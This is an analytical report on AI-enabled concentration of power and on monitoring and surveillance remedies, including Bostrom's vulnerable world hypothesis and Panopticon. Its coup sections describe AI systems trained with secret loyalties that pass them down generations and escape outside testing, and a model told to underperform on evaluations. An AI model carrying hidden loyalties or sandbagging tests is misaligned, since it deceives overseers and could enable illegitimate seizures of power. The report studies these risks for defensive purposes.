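# Monitoring and surveillance as remedies for AI-enabled concentration of power

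## How AI could concentrate power, and what monitoring means

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can impose its will on a society without effective checks. Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to make this much easier to achieve, because AI systems could do the work for which rulers and plotters have always needed other people. One family of remedies relies on monitoring, which means systematically observing people, organisations, AI systems or hardware in the hope of noticing an attempt to seize or entrench power in time to stop it. Some proponents would monitor the whole population and some only people in high office, while others would monitor the use of AI systems, the research behind them or the computer chips they run on.

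### Why seizing power has needed many people

A ruler cannot collect taxes, guard a border or arrest opponents without help. Soldiers, officials and workers do these things, usually because they expect something in return or accept the ruler's right to command, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from this dependence, which limits even dictators and spreads some power through a society, whatever its constitution.

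This check has never required everyone to refuse, but it can fail. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some plotters needed only a few battalions because they kept the rest of the army from intervening. Even so, a few battalions contain many hundreds of soldiers, each of whom had to go along. Soldiers in mature democracies almost never attempt coups, since they are loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Other large undertakings also depend on many people's cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million people to run.

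Advanced AI could remove the need for many people's cooperation. Robots and drones that obey one commander could replace soldiers, and AI systems could carry out orders that a civil servant would have delayed, leaked or refused. A general strike loses its force when machines can keep the ports and power stations running. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped with it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cites this worry to explain part of its published statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

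Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate the size of the possible AI workforce. They start from an estimate by the research group Epoch that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies around the clock. The ten-thousandfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain, and the whole estimate depends on the assumption of equal efficiency. The three researchers think the upper end is more plausible.

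Their argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025, they stated that no existing system came near this.

### Three risk factors, and one path to a coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on advanced AI in place of the many people a coup used to need. Davidson and colleagues name three things that would make one more likely: AI systems loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

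Singular loyalty means that an institution's AI systems put its leader's orders above the law. This can happen openly. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey presidential orders. It is also hard to design a system that refuses only illegal orders. One that follows every order will follow an order to stage a coup, but one that judges legality for itself might refuse a lawful order in wartime, and generals may not trust it. The military AI of 2025 followed instructions and left legal judgments to its human operators. In a crisis, governments may deploy AI before they settle these questions.

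A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve the ministry or army that bought the system. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues conceded that in 2025 nobody could easily have trained a secret loyalty into a prominent model, because the deception was crude and the training took a great deal of technical work. They expect this to change once AI systems do most AI research. A chief executive could then order AI systems to build in a secret loyalty, without involving any engineers who might object. Each generation of systems could build the loyalty into the next, and an army could end up using a system that inherited it from several generations earlier.

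A single AI developer could gain exclusive access to the most advanced systems, or a few people within a developer could. The cost of training shuts out most competitors (the researchers cite an estimate of over a billion dollars for the largest training run by early 2027), and the first developer to automate AI research may gain a growing lead over the rest. A government might also merge all advanced development into one project for security. Within a developer, executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted use of systems that ordinary staff may use only in part, and automation would reduce the number of staff. The few people left could hide how capable their systems are, for instance by instructing a model to do badly on tests.

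The two kinds of loyalty are most dangerous where governments and armies use AI on a large scale. Exclusive access is dangerous even without such use, because a group far ahead in weapons design or hacking could build its own armed force or hack into someone else's military systems.

One of the report's short fictional scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the US government gathers advanced AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, directed by Nathan Reeves.

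1. Reeves's team builds an AI system that can improve itself. He gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
2. He comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology. An AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
3. He gives the order, and each generation of systems passes the hidden loyalty to its successor. Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing, because the project's abilities have outrun everyone else's.
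4. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks built on these systems.
5. The President tries to escalate a conflict abroad. Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals cannot countermand the machines.

This scenario depends most on the third step. If a rival developer had been nearly as capable, someone outside the project could have examined the drones competently. Davidson and colleagues therefore rate the danger much higher when a single project leads, though they still consider it serious when several do. They also describe shorter routes to power. In one, a President hacks the army's robots. In another, an elected leader uses superior AI strategists to dismantle the checks on the office one by one.

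Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar described such a future in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Elections continue, but AI systems supplied by large technology companies shape the choice of candidates. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best state handout, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment out of public view. Governments that draw their revenue from AI companies have less reason to care what citizens want, as happens in some oil states. No single act in this scenario is forbidden. 80,000 Hours reserves the term "extreme power concentration" for a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, and notes that even a successful coup in the most powerful country would fall short of this. This report uses a less demanding definition, which a single captured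 society is enough to meet.

### Who can use the strongest systems now

The events of 2026 mostly concern exclusive access. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company said it did not plan to offer to the general public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

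Access then widened in steps. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A week later the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with protections that pass some risky requests to a weaker model. The less restricted Mythos 5 went only to organisations already in the programme. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, with separate access for vetted security researchers and the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

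The companies do not decide alone who can use their models. In June the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Late that month it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). It was unclear at the time which ones.

AI companies use some models internally without releasing them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers an August report in which Anthropic described an unreleased system that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company called it a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than Mythos had been. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged at the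 start of September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

By November the gap had apparently grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they sell. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence that the unreleased models are strong, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does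 not make it safe, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

All this fits a forecast that Davidson and colleagues made a year before Mythos, that developers would withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons. It falls well short of the exclusive access in the Reeves story. Anthropic released a guarded model of the Mythos class, Fable 5, to the general public, more than 200 organisations have had access to a less restricted one, and whole workforces use the internal models. None of these accounts describes an executive with a powerful system that colleagues cannot use. At present, the divide is between a couple of companies, with the government closely involved, and everyone else. It results from a policy of keeping dangerous tools from criminals, so it would probably have appeared even if nobody involved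 wanted power.

There is less to report on loyalty. Governments are adopting AI quickly, but the number of uses doesn't show whom the systems obey. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, found 3,611 active or planned uses in the list the Trump administration disclosed in April, 70% more than in the Biden administration's last list.

### What monitoring means, and who watches whom

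Monitoring is the widest of several overlapping terms. Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people in order to influence or stop what they do, as when police run a network of street cameras. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre is monitoring but puts nobody under surveillance. In sousveillance, from the French *sous*, "under", people subject to power observe those who hold it, as when a bystander films an arrest. Transparency is the condition in which outsiders can see what an organisation does, for example because inspectors have a right of entry or because the organisation publishes its own records. Under mutual transparency, watchers and watched can observe each other.

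Monitoring alone doesn't stop anyone from concentrating power, so its designers also have to decide what counts as a warning sign and who may act on one. The proposals fall into five groups by what they would monitor.

| What is watched | Who watches | A typical warning sign | What a sighting triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A state or international authority, largely through automated screening | Someone prepares a forbidden act | Police step in before the act |
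| Powerful people | Legislatures, courts, auditors, journalists, citizens, rivals in office | A concealed order, deal or plan | Publicity, investigation, removal from office, prosecution |
| The use of AI systems | The company or agency that runs them, outside auditors, government overseers | A request to get around security or plant a secret loyalty | A blocked request, human review, loss of access, a report to the authorities |
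| Chips and data centres | Governments, international inspectors, devices on the chips themselves | A large undeclared training run, or chips missing from the count | Questions, inspection, sanctions, in some designs a shutdown |
| AI research | Other developers, academics, governments, the public | A suspicious training method, or one developer far ahead | Outside tests and objections, and competitors who copy the advance |

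Watching everyone is surveillance in the full sense. Its best-known advocate in theory is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His vulnerable world hypothesis concerns technologies so destructive that a civilisation could survive them only with far stronger policing or global governance. His response is preventive policing, the capacity to detect and stop forbidden acts before they happen.

Proposals to watch the powerful are much narrower, covering perhaps a few thousand heads of state, generals, senior officials and AI executives. In the Prometheus story, Reeves himself would be monitored, and a congressional committee might ask why his human researchers were disappearing. The methods range from ordinary audits to lie detection.

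When the object of monitoring is the use of AI systems, the evidence is a log of what people asked the systems to do and what the systems did. Reeves's order to embed the hidden loyalty would appear in that log. Davidson and colleagues include logging and review among their countermeasures. The watcher may itself be an AI system that reads the logs and passes doubtful cases to a person.

Monitoring of chips and data centres is possible because developers need a great deal of compute, or computing power, to train and run advanced AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips. Inspectors can count these chips and measure electricity use. Engineers can also build into a chip, or attach to it, a hardware-enabled mechanism that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. Much of this work aims at verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement without having to trust its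 word. In Reeves's case, monitoring could reveal that his project was training a new generation of systems, and roughly on what scale.

The last group would make the research itself public. The AI 2040 plan proposes total research transparency, under which developers would publish nearly all their work on the most advanced AI but keep the weights secret. The weights are the learned numbers needed to run a finished model. Reeves's competitors and critics could then read how he trained his systems without anyone having to search his office.

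## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its case for universal surveillance

Watching everyone is the most intrusive of the five kinds of monitoring, and it has the most carefully developed argument behind it. Nick Bostrom made that argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he was concerned with destructive technologies, not coups.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that people have been careful. A ball cannot go back in the urn, since people cannot un-invent a technology.

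Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough.

Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the knowledge further. If he and Albert Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found the method anyway, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

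Bostrom expects that if nuclear bombs had been easy to make, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass. The authorities use paid informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring to find people who possess forbidden materials, and execute them. In the pessimistic version, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Before the research was done, nobody could have known that bombs would be hard to make.

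### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that make devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He uses "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which has three relevant features.

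1. **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. **Limited capacity for global governance.** There is no reliable way to solve worldwide coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
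3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Even well-run countries have murders, so some failure of policing is normal. Societies survive it because a murderer can usually kill only a few people.

Bostrom also defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is over 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

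Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the damage would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" illustrates a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. An attack that is harder to carry out can still pose this danger if it does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within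 a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. That would be over 8,000 people today. They would not need to coordinate, since a few hundred of them destroying one city each would be enough to devastate civilisation.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so. Missile submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because neither side expected a surprise attack to destroy all of the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Fear of the other side could then have driven either government to attack.

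A Type-2b vulnerability, "worse global warming", arises when a great many people each gain by doing something that is only slightly harmful alone but disastrous in combination. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, in which ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.

In the remaining kind, Type-0, people reasonably adopt a technology because its benefits seem to outweigh its drawbacks, and a hidden risk accidentally destroys them. Bostrom calls this "surprising strangelets", after a very unlikely scenario in which a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. A real miscalculation makes the worry easier to take seriously. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not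 contribute. Fortunately, scientists were right when they calculated, before the first nuclear test in 1945, that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Only the Type-1 case depends on people who are willing to destroy civilisation. In the other cases, generals, drivers or physicists with ordinary motives would cause the catastrophe, and surveillance of private citizens would do much less to prevent it.

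### Why Bostrom rejects narrower remedies

Bostrom considers it unrealistic to stop all technological development, because invention would have to end almost everywhere. He would also count permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Researchers could, for example, avoid work on laser methods that might make uranium enrichment cheaper. This delays the danger, but it offers no lasting protection if attack remains easier than defence.

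Changing people's motives would also reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation. It might be one, a hundred or many thousands, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers is less than a third of one step, so it would make a difference in only a few of the possible cases.

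Bostrom makes a similar argument about self-interest. In his example, an act saves each person a fixed share of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. A saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2% to tempt half of them, they would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

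More specific measures have gaps too. Secrets leak, and other scientists rediscover them. Governments can restrict rare materials, as they do with plutonium, but not materials that are already widely available. The threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. A cautious developer can't stop a reckless competitor. Bostrom accepts that each of these measures would help against some dangers, but rejects them as general solutions.

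This leaves preventive policing, to stop individuals and small groups, and global governance, to stop states. Some technologies would require both. If one misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, every country would have to prevent misuse within its borders, and a single refusal would endanger everyone. Bostrom likens a state that refused, citing personal freedom or a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He thinks a world with both capacities could withstand most vulnerabilities and continue its research.

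The global authority in this argument need not be democratic, or even fully legitimate. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower could fill the role if it were dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else, and power would then be concentrated on a world scale.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive preventive policing might look like. The name refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any cell. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

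If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In the few cases where a wearer continues after repeated warnings, police may make an arrest. People may remove their tags only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. Encrypting a message would not hide it, since the cameras could record what a person typed.

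The system has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI systems and people watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see each suspicious recording without identifying details, and it goes to the authorities only if at least ten of the citizens think it should. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

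### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost around $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, and he does not derive it from the cost of equipment or staff.

The claim is true only if world GDP per head is above $14,000, since $140 is 1% of that. In 2019 GDP per head was a little over $11,000 at market exchange rates, so $140 was about 1.2% of it. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, it was around $17,500, so the share was 0.8%. Covering all 7.7 billion people would have cost nearly $1.1 trillion a year. Market rates are probably the better guide to most of that cost, because cameras, chips and data centres sell at similar prices worldwide, and by that measure the claim was slightly wrong when Bostrom made it. GDP per head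 at market rates has since risen to roughly $14,000, so the claim would be about right today if the price were still $140, but part of that rise is inflation, which would also push up the price.

The cost as a share of GDP would also differ widely from the world average in some countries. Where GDP per head is $1,000, the system would cost 14% of GDP. Richer countries would presumably have to pay for poorer ones, because a gap in coverage anywhere could make the whole system fail.

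The budget allows for little human judgement. If an officer cost $14,000 a year, the entire $140 per person would pay for one officer per hundred people, with nothing left for equipment. The software would therefore have to do nearly all the watching very accurately. One false alarm per person per year would add up to more than 22 million a day worldwide, and officers would have to find a few thousand real plotters among them.

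Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figures for these savings, and they depend on the system working as he describes.

### Why he would build it before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system after someone discovers a black ball. A leading laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might then explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments could have only days or hours to respond, whereas a reliable system would take many years to build, even after the public had agreed to it.

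International agreement could take longer still. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that the world has spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, in 2018 dollars. Some governments might deny the danger of a future technology, or be unable to explain the danger without telling attackers how to use the technology.

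Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which whoever controls the system uses it for oppression. He suggests that the risk might be reduced by structured transparency, a design that requires several parties' consent and limits what each can see. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a more dangerous one begun in panic. He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

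The argument about timing is persuasive for cameras, networks and trained staff, which no government could assemble in a week, but it is weaker for detection. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance works only if preparations for an attack are visible and differ from innocent behaviour. Before the discovery, developers could not know which behaviour their software should look for. Operators could update it quickly once they understood the method, but the update would come in time only if they understood it before the first attackers did.

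### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", though people often read him as recommending the Panopticon. He said it identifies two weaknesses in the world order and the capacities needed to remove them, and he acknowledged that these capacities carry "massive risks". Cherwell's article on a talk he gave in April 2019, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, describes him as arguing in favour of mass surveillance.

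Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, a general ability to survive black balls requires much stronger preventive policing and global governance. This gives a reason to develop them that is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He treats whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He reaches no overall verdict on surveillance, because he deliberately leaves out most of the case against it. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, not surveillance for petty crime or political dissent.

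The misreading is still understandable. In his list of policy implications, Bostrom writes that a general defence "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He also writes that such a system might be worth having even if it made totalitarianism more likely. His practical suggestions are much milder, and people can support all of them without accepting the Panopticon. He would begin with the areas where black balls seem most likely, by tracking important biological materials, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that individuals don't need to own the machines.

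### How many people want mass destruction?

Bostrom's figure of one person in a million is a guess, based on the variety of human motives. The terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman partly support it in *Existential Terrorism* (2023). They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to exterminate humanity. But they also point out that an attack on this scale is much harder for one person than for a group, and that members of a group usually need to share a motive. Few ideologies could supply such a motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three candidates: the belief that the world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it, extreme environmentalism, and the view that ending all life is justified because it would end suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the last.

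The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to start an apocalyptic war and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people and injured thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or a global collapse in the near to medium term, although they cannot rule it out.

This is good evidence against the five-person plot to make a pathogen, but weaker evidence against "easy nukes", where each attacker works alone. Bostrom's threshold is also lower than theirs, and his attackers need not want to end civilisation, since someone who destroys one city for revenge or ransom adds to the total. The need for accomplices may also be temporary. AI systems that could do the work of expert colleagues would help a lone attacker as they would help a lone ruler, by replacing people who might refuse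 or go to the police.

A count of potential mass murderers also leaves out much of the danger. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, supplements the study of such people by also asking who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe if one happened. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, heads of government would be most responsible, and a system for watching ordinary citizens might not cover them at all.

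### Can anyone see a black ball coming?

Some people doubt that black balls exist. The scientist Michael Nielsen calls this position the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) observes that many technologists assume a friendly world without defending the assumption. He held the same view for most of his life but now has doubts.

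One argument for a friendly world is that any catastrophe that is very easy to cause would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that only a few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while a researcher who understands the science can go straight to a dangerous one. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, one person might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it.

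The hypothesis is hard to test because it covers every technology that people might ever invent, and a long run of safe inventions cannot rule out a dangerous one later. Nielsen thinks that evidence can still make it more or less plausible. He adds that the danger of a technology depends on what surrounds it. Fire threatens a city less when the city has fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and good vaccines might similarly make an engineered virus survivable. The hypothesis already allows for this, because a virus that existing defences could contain would not be a black ball. But someone who expects defences to keep up has a reason to think the hypothesis less likely, and so has a weaker reason to accept surveillance.

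In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a 2024 reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom gives up too early on avoiding black balls. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show which lines of research lead to danger. He points out that a good mechanic can find a fault without knowing all of a car's tens of thousands of parts, because the mechanic understands how groups of parts work together. Forecasters could build the map from patent analysis, expert surveys and mathematical methods for ranking uncertain options. Governments could then steer research away from the danger and would have less need to watch everyone.

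A mechanic, however, has seen many broken cars, while nobody has experience of technologies that do not yet exist. To show that sceptics are too quick to call things impossible, Ćirković cites Orville Wright's prediction that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. But Wright's mistake also shows that a leading expert can badly misjudge the future of his own field. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine", and he might well have left the atomic bomb off the map.

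An accurate map could also be dangerous. Nielsen describes an interview in which the weapons designer Ted Taylor said that a crude nuclear bomb could be very simple, but withheld important details. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. A public map of black balls would give attackers many such hints, and an unpublished one would be hard to keep secret, for the same reasons Szilard fails in Bostrom's story. A partial map still seems useful in fields such as biotechnology, where researchers already know roughly where the dangers lie.

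### Does oppression create the people it is meant to catch?

Ćirković also objects that Bostrom hardly asks what produces the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it, through repression and through ideologies that glorify destruction. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later, having come to despise humanity, she invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth.

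If he is right, universal surveillance could increase the danger it was built to prevent. Stronger monitoring would make societies more totalitarian, which would make more people willing to destroy civilisation, and governments would respond with more monitoring. Ćirković would therefore put more effort into limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising their followers and victims. He offers this and the map as additions to Bostrom's proposals, and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

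Ćirković's evidence is thin, because he draws on a novel and on scholarship about totalitarian ideology but does not examine the histories of actual attackers. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan and turned to violence after failing to win seats in parliament, so totalitarianism is at most one of several sources of such violence. If, as Bostrom calculates, halving the residual would reduce the risk only slightly, then doubling it should increase the risk only slightly, and a surveillance system that stopped nearly every attack could more than offset the increase. Ćirković's vicious circle would be most dangerous under a system oppressive enough to radicalise people but too unreliable to catch them.

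## Does the argument for surveillance extend to seizures of power?

Bostrom argued for surveillance as a way to prevent mass destruction. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress could cause, briefly suggests that surveillance might also work against people trying to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse first list it among the dangers, because AI could help an authoritarian government pick dissenters out of vast amounts of data. They then add that it could help to identify and stop bioterrorists or "a group plotting a coup".

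This is a passing remark. A full argument for surveillance would depend on at least four premises:

1. A small group could use AI to seize power.
2. The group's preparations would be visible, and would look different from lawful conduct.
3. The watchers would be independent of the plotters and able to act against them.
4. No less intrusive measure would be enough.

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely an AI-enabled coup is. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of one in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up". He multiplied two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%, to get 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president might try. He thinks a company would face greater technical obstacles than a president, who could openly ask for obedient machines.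 The company would have to keep control of hundreds of AI systems running different weapons, while the armed forces were already checking their equipment for foreign sabotage. Even a very rough estimate of 10% is enough to justify looking for safeguards.

However, if AI replaces a plotter's accomplices, it also makes the plot harder to detect. Hundreds of conspirators have to talk to one another, whereas an executive who gives instructions to an AI system may never mention the plan to another person. The evidence would then be in the system's records, which street cameras and phone taps would miss.

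### How would-be rulers differ from mass murderers

Bostrom limits his case for surveillance to acts that nearly everyone condemns, including powerful people. An engineered plague would threaten generals and billionaires along with everyone else, so they have good reason to support a system that prevents one. A seizure of power would divide them, because some would gain from it. The people with the most influence over a surveillance system would include many of the people it most needs to monitor. And although most citizens of a democracy condemn coups in general, they often disagree about whether a particular act is one.

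Bostrom also doubts that watching citizens helps much when the danger comes from governments. He is writing about war, and notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. His doubt applies at least as well to a coup led by a head of state, who would normally command the police and intelligence services that carry out the surveillance.

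Would-be rulers are in one respect easier to stop than some of the attackers Bostrom describes. The police have to intercept every attacker who is willing to die, but someone who wants to rule has to survive and win, so the risk of failure can deter him. A plotter who values ruling twice as much as he fears prison will go ahead if his chance of success, *p*, satisfies 2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if it is above one in three. If a plot that stays hidden has a 60% chance of success, he tries. If he also believes there is an even chance that someone will expose him first, his overall chance falls to 30% and he gives up.

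The watchers therefore don't have to catch everyone, and they may not have to arrest anyone, since publicity alone could ruin the plan. But the plotter has to know that exposure is likely, so a secret surveillance programme would not deter him. Exposure also has to come early, because a plotter who learns that he is under suspicion and expects prison anyway may act at once.

### Do takeovers need secrecy?

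*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Davidson's institute, Forethought, makes the more general claim that takeovers typically require secrecy, because they go against the wishes of too many people to "survive transparency". If this is true, anything that makes secrets harder to keep should also make takeovers harder, though the claim fits some takeovers much better than others.

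The argument for surveillance fits a plot by junior officers well. Davidson explained on AXRP how military coups work, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, or they gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone has agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know that others agree with them.

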